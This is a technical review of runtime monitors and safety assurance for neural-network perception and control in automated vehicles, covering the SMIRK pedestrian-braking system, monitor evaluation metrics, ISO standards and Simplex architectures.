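### The evidence for the stop-sign detector

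The score of 0.90 has to hold across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins requires images for every viable combination, which is fewer than the full 1,728.

Hawkins's dataset contains about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. Spread evenly, the images would number about 30 per combination, or less than one for each class. Most real images would also show good weather, and Hawkins finds too few with heavy rain. Developers fill such gaps with artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and check a random sample of the generated ones. Part of the evidence therefore depends on how closely artificial rain resembles real rain to a neural network, which people can't easily judge by eye.

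The images come from German roads, but the car is for the UK. The developers remove signs that do not apply in the UK, and argue that the camera that took the images performs comparably to the car's. They log their design decisions, train many candidate models and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false detections.

People who did not develop the model then build a separate dataset to verify it. This dataset has extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. In fog, the network has to do at least as well as a competent human driver. The testers gradually increase artificial haze in the images until the model fails. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

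This is useful evidence because it shows where the model stops being reliable. Hawkins suggests that the developers may have to renegotiate a safety requirement that includes thicker fog, so that the system operates only up to a certain fog level. The car would then need to detect when the fog has reached that level. Since 0.5 is a setting on an image filter, someone would have to convert it into a quantity the car can measure, such as visibility in metres.

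### What the detector's runtime checks can catch

Hawkins proposes a few measures that work while the car is driving. Software can reject images before they reach the network if they are too dark or noisy, or if they show camera damage or dead pixels. A rejection could put the wider system into a safe state. The car also combines the network's detections with information from other channels, and could use its GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is at that location.

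Rejecting images requires engineers to know in advance which image defects cause errors. Such a check would not reject a sharp, well-lit image of a stop sign that the network misses because of a sticker. Comparing the network's detections with a map could catch that error even if no one had thought of stickers, because the map shows a stop sign at the junction. But the map would not show a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning.

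The example gives much less detail about these measures than about the model. Hawkins gives no limit for darkness or noise, no rate of missed failures or false alarms for the image check, and no time within which the car must react. He does not define the safe state either. Stopping as soon as an image is too dark would be dangerous at the entrance to a tunnel, where a camera may need a moment to adjust. These gaps do not necessarily mean that Hawkins considers the checks less important, since he presents the example as a single pass through a process that developers would normally repeat many times, and it does not address every requirement.

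### Related documents and revisions

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report for all sectors, classifies AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level depends on the task the AI performs. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI as the function itself and AI as a safety mechanism, and ISO matches these uses to levels A1, A2 and C. The technology class depends on the complexity of the problem and on how well existing safety standards transfer to the technology. For Class I, existing standards such as ISO 26262 are enough. A pedestrian detector is unlikely to qualify, because many of the methods in ISO 26262 need a complete specification, which the detector lacks.

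A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation and will contain requirements. The scope of its first part includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to DIN's German project entry, *Artificial intelligence*. This would cover a hand-written monitor around a neural network. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives application examples, closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC does not appear to have published any part yet.

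The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, was still current in June 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 is also still available, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. A plan to split it into two new specifications ended in March, when ISO abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. ISO now plans full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will cover general requirements. A catalogue lists both as newly registered projects under the date 7 October 2026, which may be a planned date. Neither has a draft for public vote at that stage, so manufacturers will probably be working with the 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800 for some years.

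### The missing threshold

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 describe how to organize a safety argument, but an engineer cannot learn from them whether a monitor is good enough. With no number to compare it with, an assessor might accept a weak monitor because the argument for it is well organized. ISO acknowledges in ISO/PAS 8800 that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology is changing quickly.

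The variety of uses is a good reason not to set one number for all monitors. Suppose a network makes dangerous errors at a rate λ, a monitor catches a share *m* of them, and the driver catches a share *d* of the rest. The remaining rate is

λ × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *d*)

If the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and the target is one per million hours, a level 2 car whose driver catches 99% of errors needs a monitor that catches 90%. A driverless car needs one that catches 99.9%. With the 90% monitor, the driverless car would have 100 times as many dangerous errors as the target allows. A false alarm may cause a warning sound in the level 2 car, but it may make the driverless car stop in a live lane.

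A standard can set numerical targets that vary with the function, as ISO 26262 does for random hardware failures, but measuring a monitor's performance is harder. A manufacturer can use data on similar chips to estimate how often a chip will fail, whereas the share of errors that a monitor catches depends heavily on which errors are in the test. A monitor could catch 99% of errors caused by artificial fog and very few of those that nobody expected. A fixed target for that share might encourage manufacturers to test with errors that are easy to catch.

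ISO was probably right to leave out the number, but it could be stricter about what manufacturers have to measure. ISO/PAS 8800 already requires an argument that the chosen measures are effective, and pass/fail criteria for each test. It could also require manufacturers to state every safety-relevant monitor's rate of missed failures, rate of false alarms, detection delay and test conditions. This requirement would work for any vehicle function and would let assessors compare monitors. They cannot do so with the stop-sign example, which gives performance figures only for the model.

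## SMIRK: monitoring a pedestrian detector whose failures cannot be listed

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 leave the manufacturer to decide what a monitor should measure and how well it has to work. The engineers who must specify this often do not know how. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about the problem, including a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and several people who build perception software. Eight worked at five companies, among them a carmaker and a developer of automated driving, and two were academic researchers. Two interviewers questioned each person for 60 to 90 minutes, and the team then sorted the answers into 17 difficulties.

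### What engineers find hard to specify

For ordinary software, an engineer can write a failure model, which traces how a fault in one part spreads until the system fails. For example, a stuck pedal sensor leads to an incorrect torque request and then to unwanted acceleration, and the engineer can derive a check from each step. But four of the interviewees said they could see only what went into their learned model and what came out. One developer of automated driving functions could not tell whether a bad result came from classification, planning or execution.

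The reason was partly commercial. The same developer said the network was a black box because "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid such restrictive secrecy. This would help, but access to the weights alone would not give engineers a failure model, because nobody can interpret them.

Five interviewees had trouble choosing a quantity to monitor and a limit for it. To justify a rule such as "raise an alarm if confidence falls below 0.6", an engineer needs to know how often detections with a confidence of 0.6 are wrong, and whether the wrong ones are dangerous. The interviewees often did not know how confidence related to actual performance.

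A monitor also needs computing power, which is scarce in a car. It has to be small or run on a separate device. If it shares a processor with the detector, it may delay the detector. It can also reject correct detections. One interviewee objected to how companies now rely on monitors, because this moves responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor when the two should share it.

Ten interviews can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. The companies' contacts helped choose the interview candidates, and the study's quoted complaints about suppliers and computing power both come from one person.

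### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK is a research system for automatic emergency braking whose code, data and safety documents are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of Swedish companies and research institutes built it. It runs only in a simulator, and its developers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. They made its operational design domain as easy as they could: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

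SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and software calculates the time until the car would hit it. If this is less than 4 s, SMIRK continues.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A few hand-written rules reject detections that make no physical sense, such as a flying pedestrian.
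5. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The detector is YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used network that finds and labels objects in a single pass over the image. It has about 7.5 million parameters. The developers trained it on simulated images and configured it to accept detections with a confidence of at least 0.448. They chose this threshold because it gave one false detection per 1,000 images on the 27,843 images set aside for tuning.

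The monitor in the third step runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, and an alarm prevents the car from braking. If the detector misses someone, the monitor has nothing to check. The monitor therefore protects against needless braking, but it cannot reduce missed braking and may increase it by rejecting a real pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues chose this design after a hazard analysis. Like the earlier analysis for emergency braking, it treated needless braking as harder for the driver to correct than missed braking. After an alarm, the fallback is to leave braking to the driver, which is reasonable only if the driver is watching the road.

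### The autoencoder and its threshold

The second network is an autoencoder. One half compresses an image to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size, and the other half tries to rebuild the image from them. The developers trained it on the same kind of images as the detector, so it should rebuild a familiar pedestrian well and a strange object badly. The monitor measures the difference as the mean squared error over the *n* values that make up the image:

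error = (1/*n*) × Σ (original value − rebuilt value)²

The monitor raises an alarm if the error exceeds 0.004. If the values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.06.

The developers included a known number of cylinders in the tuning images as outliers, meaning objects that are not pedestrians. They set the threshold so that the autoencoder rejected roughly as many images as there were outliers. If 100 out of 10,000 images showed cylinders, for example, they would choose the value that 100 images exceeded. However, the rejected images may not be the ones that show cylinders. The threshold also depends on how many cylinders the developers happened to include, and nobody knows what share of objects on a real road will be outliers.

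The developers tried several inputs for the autoencoder. When given the whole image, it responded to large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but not to a cone in the road, which changed too few pixels. The developers now cut out the area the detector has marked and stretch it to the proportions of an average pedestrian. The autoencoder still could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, probably because few of the training images showed people that close, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 m away.

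If the monitor rejects an object once, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for as long as it remains in view. The developers could adopt this rule because their design domain never contains more than one object.

### Fewer false detections, more missed pedestrians

The training images showed a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual clothes. Engineers who had not worked on the model then tested it on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

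| Measure | Detector alone | With monitor | Limit in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 3% |

The monitor rejected every false detection of a cube or pyramid, although its developers had tuned it only with cylinders. This is evidence that it can work without a list of the objects that might confuse the detector. Without the monitor, SMIRK would have exceeded its own limit on false detections.

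But the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927, because the monitor rejected 2,762 correct detections. (One table gives 2,972, which does not fit the other figures.) Of the rejected detections, 2,546 showed the construction worker, whom the detector alone had missed in only 54 images. These misses are especially serious because construction workers often work on roads. Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference, but his clothes may have looked unlike anything the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct.

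An earlier test by the developers had not shown this. It used a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual clothes, and the monitor added only 20 misses within 50 m. From that test alone, they could have concluded that the monitor causes almost no additional misses.

The limit for sequences is also less clear than the table suggests. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

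In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and never braked for a geometric shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had hardly slowed when it hit them. The developers then repeated the scenarios with speeds and distances changed at random by up to 10%, and SMIRK again made the right decision each time.

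That makes 50 correct decisions to brake. Even if these were a random sample of the situations SMIRK could meet, 50 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. Four of the original scenarios included the construction worker, and the monitor accepted him in all of them, so the system tests did not reveal the weakness seen in the image tests.

### The argument that SMIRK is safe

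The developers organized their evidence with AMLAS, a University of York method for building an assurance argument for a learned component. Its six stages cover the argument's scope, safety requirements, data, training, model tests and tests of the complete system. They support the claim that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the design domain. AMLAS requires 34 documents, even for a system that only has to recognize one pedestrian on an empty road.

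The argument is easy to follow because each requirement can be traced to a test and a numerical result. For example, "reject input that does not resemble the training data" leads to the autoencoder and then to its results on cubes and pyramids. But the argument is only as strict as the limits it uses, and the 7% limit on missed pedestrians is loose enough that a monitor can make misses 18 times as frequent and still pass. The argument also depends on the earlier hazard analysis having produced the right requirements.

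The simulator is a more serious limitation. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that its scenes hardly vary, apart from moving clouds, and that nothing appears unless a developer puts it there. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all geometric shapes share another. Real roads have statues, advertisements showing people, deer, and coats hanging on fences. The monitor's rejection of every pyramid is little evidence that it would reject these objects, and the result for the construction worker suggests that it would also reject many unusually dressed people.

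### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The car needs a monitor that detects wrong outputs, but SMIRK's monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, which the detector can still handle correctly. For example, the construction worker was unfamiliar, and the detector still found him in nearly every image.

The detector also fails on fairly ordinary inputs. The pedestrian touched the edge of the picture in 1,031 of the test images, and the detector missed 165 of them. It missed the same number in total within 50 m, so these are probably the same images. People walk into the picture from the side throughout the training data, so the monitor would have been unlikely to reject these images even if it had examined them. In ISO/PAS 8800 terms, each miss is an output insufficiency.

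| | Detector is right | Detector is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | No alarm, correctly | No alarm: a missed failure |
| Unfamiliar input | A false alarm | An alarm, correctly |

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, use a simulated pedestrian crossing a street to show that a disturbed image is not necessarily dangerous. Their detector still found the pedestrian when the image contained smoke or a grid of missing patches, but sun glare was dangerous because it made the detector miss the pedestrian.

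*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, by several of the same researchers, makes the general case. In their summary of it, Ferreira and colleagues add that "out-of-distribution" has no clear definition. They would still test monitors on each kind of unfamiliar input, because a monitor that catches errors caused by noise may miss those caused by strange objects.

In some cases, an unfamiliar input guarantees an error. A network that can label only cars, people and buildings cannot correctly label a dog that runs across the road. A monitor like SMIRK's is well suited to such cases. It is much less useful when the network can output the correct label but may not do so, as with every pedestrian.

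### Asking the network how sure it is

Another kind of monitor estimates how uncertain the detector is. The simplest version uses the detector's own confidence scores, which can be high even when it is wrong. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes several better methods. One is an ensemble, in which several separately trained networks process the same image and the monitor compares their outputs. Another, called Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network several times on the same image and switches off a random set of its units each time.

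Comparing answers separates two situations that a single score confuses. Suppose four networks each give a 50% chance that a dark shape is a person. They agree that the image is ambiguous. If two of them are certain it is a person and the other two are certain it is not, the average is again 50%, but now they disagree. A quantity called mutual information measures the disagreement:

mutual information = uncertainty of the average answer − average uncertainty of the answers

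The average answer has an uncertainty of 1 bit in both cases. Each undecided network also has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. Each certain network has an uncertainty of 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Disagreement of this kind often means that the training data was not enough to determine the answer. Rahman and colleagues cite a driving simulator experiment in which mutual information showed promise for predicting that a car was about to crash.

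Uncertainty is more relevant than unfamiliarity because it concerns the answer itself. If all four networks recognise the construction worker, the monitor can accept the detection despite his unusual clothes. But if the networks share a gap in their training data, they can all be wrong with high confidence, and the monitor will find no disagreement between them.

Missed pedestrians are difficult for this method to detect too. A detector normally attaches a score to each box it draws, so if it draws no box around a person, the monitor has no score to check. The monitor would have to look for weaker signals elsewhere in the image, which would produce more false alarms.

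Ensembles also run into the limits on computing power that the interviewees described. SMIRK's median processing time was 22 ms per image, so running five such networks in sequence would take 110 ms, more than the 100 ms between images.

### Safety gained and availability lost

A monitor that stops the car all the time would prevent nearly every collision. Guerin and colleagues therefore propose three measures that have to be read together:

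- Safety gain is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety the system would have with perfect perception minus the safety it has with the monitor.
- Availability cost is how much of its task the system completes without the monitor minus how much it completes with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger of the unmonitored system. To use the measures, an engineer has to decide what counts as safe and as progress, and this choice can change the result completely.

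The researchers tested the monitor with a simulated car and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. If the image had too little contrast or a detection appeared implausibly suddenly, the monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. They ran the scene 53 times with different disturbances to the image and scored the monitor in two ways.

| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
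|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and rarely interfered. The second score shows that about 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, which prevented only half of these and reduced availability by 80%. The safety figures are rough because they rest on only about eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented roughly four. Availability fell so far partly because, in this set-up, a car that stopped once stayed stopped until the end of the run. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, although the stop might already have caused a rear-end collision.

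A false alarm can also make the system less safe, which the first way of scoring ignores. Guerin and colleagues describe a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. Its monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored by how many unsafe places it rejected, but only about a third when scored by where the drone landed, because rejecting a good landing place sometimes left nothing better. SMIRK has the same problem, because the construction worker loses the protection of the emergency brake each time the monitor wrongly rejects him. This error should therefore count against safety as well as availability, and it would be much more serious in a car with no driver to brake instead. The Cruise, Uber and Waymo incidents are real examples of harmful fallbacks.

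### A monitor with readable rules

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried to build a monitor whose reasons an engineer could read. Its inputs describe the conditions around the car rather than the individual object: the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and measures of brightness, contrast and sharpness.

The monitor groups similar conditions together and represents each group by a typical example. A fuzzy rule then connects the group to a prediction, for instance "if conditions resemble a dark city street on a clear night, the detector is unreliable". The rule is fuzzy because an image can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree. The degree of membership is

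1 / (1 + *d*² / σ²)

where *d* is the distance from the typical example and σ is the spread of the group. An image identical to the example has a membership of 1, and one at a distance of σ has a membership of 0.5.

The researchers trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100K, a collection of real driving scenes, and kept 2,626 for testing. The monitor found ten groups and marked two of them, dark city streets and city streets on overcast days, as unreliable. An engineer can turn these directly into limits on the operational design domain, even if the monitor works poorly while the car is driving.

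For the test, the researchers first removed images outside those limits, which left 87% of them. They then used the measures from Guerin and colleagues to compare their monitor with other classifiers and with one that raised alarms at random. These are the results for detecting any missed object:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
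| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

The fuzzy monitor hardly ever interfered, but it caught only about 4% of the errors. A second comparison counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car. In that comparison, the fuzzy monitor's safety gain was zero. The neural network caught about 85% of these misses, but its availability cost was 0.77.

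Salvi and colleagues claim that their monitor increases safety more than the alternatives while keeping the system available. Their tables support the claim about availability but not the one about safety. They argue that little safety was left to gain within the restricted design domain. This may be true of the dangerous misses, since there seem to have been only about eleven, but it does not explain the first comparison, in which the detector still missed objects in around 40% of the images.

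The comparison is also rough. All the monitors supervise the same detector on the same images, so safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for each monitor, but in the first comparison the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

A random monitor did as well as the decision tree here, which suggests that general conditions predict individual errors poorly. A detector can find twenty cars and miss the twenty-first in the same weather.

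### When errors are rare

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if dangerous errors are rare. Suppose a camera records 1,000,000 frames, and the detector makes a dangerous error in 100 of them. The monitor catches 95% of the errors and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other frames:

- useful alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- missed failures: 100 − 95 = 5
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

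Fewer than one alarm in 100 is useful. At 30 frames a second, the recording lasts a little over nine hours, with a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average.

The same monitor would look excellent in a test with 100 dangerous frames and 100 safe ones. It would raise 95 useful alarms and one false one, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. Only the proportion of errors has changed, so readers of a published result need to know how common errors were in the test data. In SMIRK's tests, 97% of the images contained a pedestrian, whereas a real emergency braking system spends nearly all its time with nobody to brake for.

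For half of the alarms to be useful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. That would still leave around ten false alarms an hour. If the designer lowers the rate by raising the threshold, the monitor will catch fewer than 95% of the errors.

### What filtering over successive frames can repair

Waiting for five alarms in a row, as in the earlier camera example, works very well if false alarms are independent from frame to frame. If false alarms occur in 1% of frames, the chance of five in a row is one in ten billion. If the monitor also has an independent 95% chance of catching a dangerous error in each frame, an error that lasts ten frames will still produce five alarms in a row 97% of the time.

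But as in the stop-sign example, successive frames are not independent. If false alarms come from objects such as a worker in unusual clothes, each object may trigger them for 30 frames in a row. The 10,000 false alarms then form about 333 groups, and a five-frame filter removes none of these groups. The car would still react needlessly about every 100 seconds. A monitor that accepts a wrong output in one frame will probably accept it in the next, so missed failures also come in groups.

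SMIRK's 2,762 extra misses included such groups. The number of five-frame sequences with at least two misses rose from 201 to 3,499. Few sequences would have contained two of the extra misses if these had been scattered singly among the images.

SMIRK makes every alarm permanent, which prolongs the effect of a single false alarm instead of filtering it out. If the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first frame but would accept them in the second, the car never brakes for that pedestrian. Without the rule, it would brake 0.1 s later, after travelling another 1.9 m at 70 km/h. Waiting for five alarms before rejecting anyone would avoid this, but SMIRK would then need a rule for what to do in the meantime. Holding back the brakes for five frames would delay braking by 0.5 s, or nearly 10 m.

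Filtering can also fill short gaps in detection. Many cars use a tracker, which predicts an object's position when the detector misses it for a few frames. In the system that Salvi and colleagues study, the tracker stops tracking an object after nine misses in a row, and a crash with a stopped car follows after five more misses. They nevertheless assume in their safety calculation that every missed frame causes a crash. The result is about 5 crashes per 10,000 frames, or 18 an hour at ten frames a second, which is far too pessimistic.

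The probability of missing the car in 14 frames in a row depends on how far the misses are related. The chance of a miss in a single frame is estimated at about 23%. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. If whatever hid the car in the first frame also hid it in the next 13, the probability would still be 23%. The real value lies between these and cannot be determined from a test on separate images.

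A tracker can also help find errors. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that follows each object over time and compares the views from two cameras. If an object disappears from one view or from the following frames without a good reason, the monitor flags a possible miss. The method needs no list of possible causes of failure, but the detector has to find the object at least once.

The sequence of detections cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector never finds. In SMIRK, the radar may track that person for four seconds while the network finds no pedestrian in 40 consecutive images. The car does not brake, because SMIRK acts on a radar object only if the camera network recognises it as a person. A check on planned motion could use the radar object directly to determine whether the car still has room to stop, but this risks more needless braking.

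## Simplex and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: checking planned motion

SMIRK brakes only if its camera network has recognised a person. A monitor can instead check where the car is about to go, and whether the car could still avoid a collision after carrying out the next command. The same check works for a command from a neural network, a hand-written planner or a person. Simplex, a control architecture from the 1990s, is a general way to do this. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of rules for road traffic that includes a formula for a safe following distance.

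### How Simplex works

A Simplex system has two controllers and a switching rule. The first controller, which may be a neural network, is unverified, meaning nobody has proved that it is safe. It normally drives because it performs better. The second, the safe controller, is simple enough for engineers to analyse and may do little more than brake. The switching rule determines which one controls the vehicle.

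A vehicle that always used its safe controller would be safe, as Musau, Hamilton and colleagues note in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), but it would lose the benefit of the better-performing, unverified controller. The switching rule therefore has to let the unverified controller drive as much as possible and still switch to the safe one in time.

Simplex relies on the safe set introduced earlier, in this case the one that belongs to the safe controller. If the vehicle starts in that set, and the rule switches before any command takes it out, the vehicle stays safe whatever the unverified controller requests. The monitor repeats four steps:

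1. Read the vehicle's state and the command that the unverified controller requests.
2. Predict the vehicle's state at the next check if it carries out that command.
3. Test whether the safe controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If it could, carry out the command. If not, switch to the safe controller now.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, the safe controller brakes at 8 m/s², and the monitor runs every 0.1 s. The car needs 25 m to stop. The learned controller requests an acceleration of 2 m/s². By the next check, the car would have travelled 2 m and reached 20.2 m/s, and it would need another 25.5 m to stop. If the obstacle is 40 m away, the monitor allows the command. If it is 27 m away, the monitor rejects the command, and the safe controller stops the car with 2 m to spare.

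This test needs no information about how the learned controller works or fails. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers do not have to reverify the protection each time they change the main controller. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in that controller. A network that triggered the brakes every minute would be useless even if it never caused a crash.

Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, as with the stopping distance above, or the monitor can simulate the safe controller's manoeuvre while the vehicle drives. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the prediction can become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. The simulated manoeuvre also has to end in a state that stays safe, such as standing still in a safe place.

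### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on the monitor's model of the world, which includes several assumptions:

- The vehicle responds as the model predicts. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the rule in the example switches much too late.
- The sensors report the vehicle's own state and the positions of obstacles to within a known error.
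- The monitor finishes each check on time and the actuators respond promptly. At 20 m/s, every 0.1 s of delay uses up 2 m.
- Other road users stay within limits that someone has set in advance. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, no controller can stop it in time.

The safe controller also has to work as its designers expect. If it needs a neural network to find the road in camera images, the vehicle still depends on a learned component after the safe controller takes over.

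Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees based on a model are invalid if the real system deviates significantly from it. One remedy is to replace single values with ranges, such as a braking deceleration of 6 to 8 m/s², and require safety across the whole range.

### Reachability on small racing cars

Reachability analysis uses such ranges to calculate a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach within a given time. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the software calculates a somewhat larger one. If this larger set touches no obstacle, no possible path does either. If it does touch one, a collision may be possible, or the overlap may lie only in the extra area.

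Musau and colleagues used this method as the switching rule for F1/10 cars, which are one-tenth-scale racing cars with a lidar (a laser rangefinder), a camera and a small computer. Twenty times a second, the monitor assumes that the requested steering and speed will stay fixed for the next second and covers the car's possible positions with boxes. It starts with ten time steps and repeatedly halves their length within a 25 ms time limit, which makes the boxes fit more tightly.

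The monitor predicts that other cars will keep their current speed and direction. If the boxes overlap a wall, a cone or another car's predicted position, the safe controller takes over. It steers towards open gaps, drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if an obstacle comes within 0.5 m.

The researchers tested this arrangement with three controllers:

- A path follower steers along the centre of the track and ignores obstacles.
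- A gap follower steers towards the largest opening. Its algorithm won the F1/10 competition in April 2019.
- A neural network steers using camera images. It learned by imitating a controller that kept to the centre of a track without obstacles.

In simulation, each controller drove at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, with and without cones, in traffic that the results label as two or three opponents. The researchers ran each of these 12 settings five times, for a minute each time. Adding up the collision rates they report gives these totals:

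| Controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

Simplex prevented all of the path follower's collisions and most of the network's. The network still collided in four of its five runs at 1.5 m/s with cones and two opponents.

Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the gap follower, but their table shows an increase. With the monitor, all ten of its collisions happened at 0.5 m/s with two opponents. It collided in every run at that setting, but never did so without the monitor. The safe controller may have obstructed the other cars, which drove at 0.5 m/s. But it caused no collisions at the higher speed settings, so obstruction is at best part of the explanation.

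Collisions remained partly because the researchers chose the safe controller for its good record and did not verify it. The switching rule also differs from the one the guarantee requires. It tests whether the requested command leads to a collision within a second, but not whether the safe controller could still avoid one after that. A car can therefore pass the test and end up where it cannot avoid a crash. Musau and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their reachability algorithm has provable guarantees but the complete architecture does not. In later experiments they eliminated all collisions by checking for them much further ahead, and the safe controller then drove far more of the time.

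The share of commands that the monitor accepts is a poor measure of a controller's safety. When the path follower drove without Simplex at 0.5 m/s among cones, it hit something in every run, even though the monitor accepted about 97% of its commands. A few bad commands are enough to cause a crash. The gap follower, at 1 m/s with cones and three opponents, never collided, but it often drove close to walls and other cars, so the monitor would have rejected 36% of its commands.

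On the car's small computer, the calculation took about 10 ms on average and exceeded its 25 ms limit in at most 0.03% of checks, compared with nearly 3% on the laptop that ran the simulation. Both computers used ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will run, so a production car would probably need an operating system that does.

Looking one second ahead is enough at 1.5 m/s but not at road speeds. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 2.5 s to stop, and predictions about other drivers become much less reliable over that time. If the car in front brakes just as hard from the same speed, it stops 25 m short of where it would be if it had kept a constant speed, as predicted.

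### Learned controllers on a delivery robot and a rover

The safe controller in the racing-car experiments was unverified. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) analyses a delivery robot's safe controller in much more detail. The robot must stay within 1 m of its planned path because it drives on pavements about 2 m wide. Its safe controller is a simple path follower with a top speed of 0.5 m/s.

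To find the safe states, from which the fallback controller reliably returns the robot to its path, the researchers simulated the controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, or about 1.19 million times. In these safe states, the robot was at most 0.681 m from the path. The robot can move 0.05 m between checks, so the researchers subtracted this distance and had it switch to the fallback controller at 0.631 m. The robot also switches if it points too far away from the path.

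They then fully trained one neural controller and stopped training another early so that it would make mistakes. These are the results from 30 simulated runs per controller on a square track:

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe controller alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
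| Undertrained network alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |

With Simplex, both networks stayed within the 1 m limit, but the undertrained one did so only because of the spare margin. It went well beyond the 0.681 m that the analysis had predicted, because the track's sharp corners produced situations that the 1.19 million simulations had not covered. Simplex also removed the networks' speed advantage, since both averaged about the same speed as the safe controller alone. But on a gently curved track, the fully trained network was almost as fast with Simplex as without it.

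A monitor also needs protection from the software it supervises. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran both on one chip under a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One machine runs the neural network, and the other runs the monitor and the safe controller. Only the second machine has access to the motors. If the network's machine crashes, runs late or is attacked, the monitor can still switch to the safe controller. This isolation is a practical way to achieve the freedom from interference that ISO 26262 requires.

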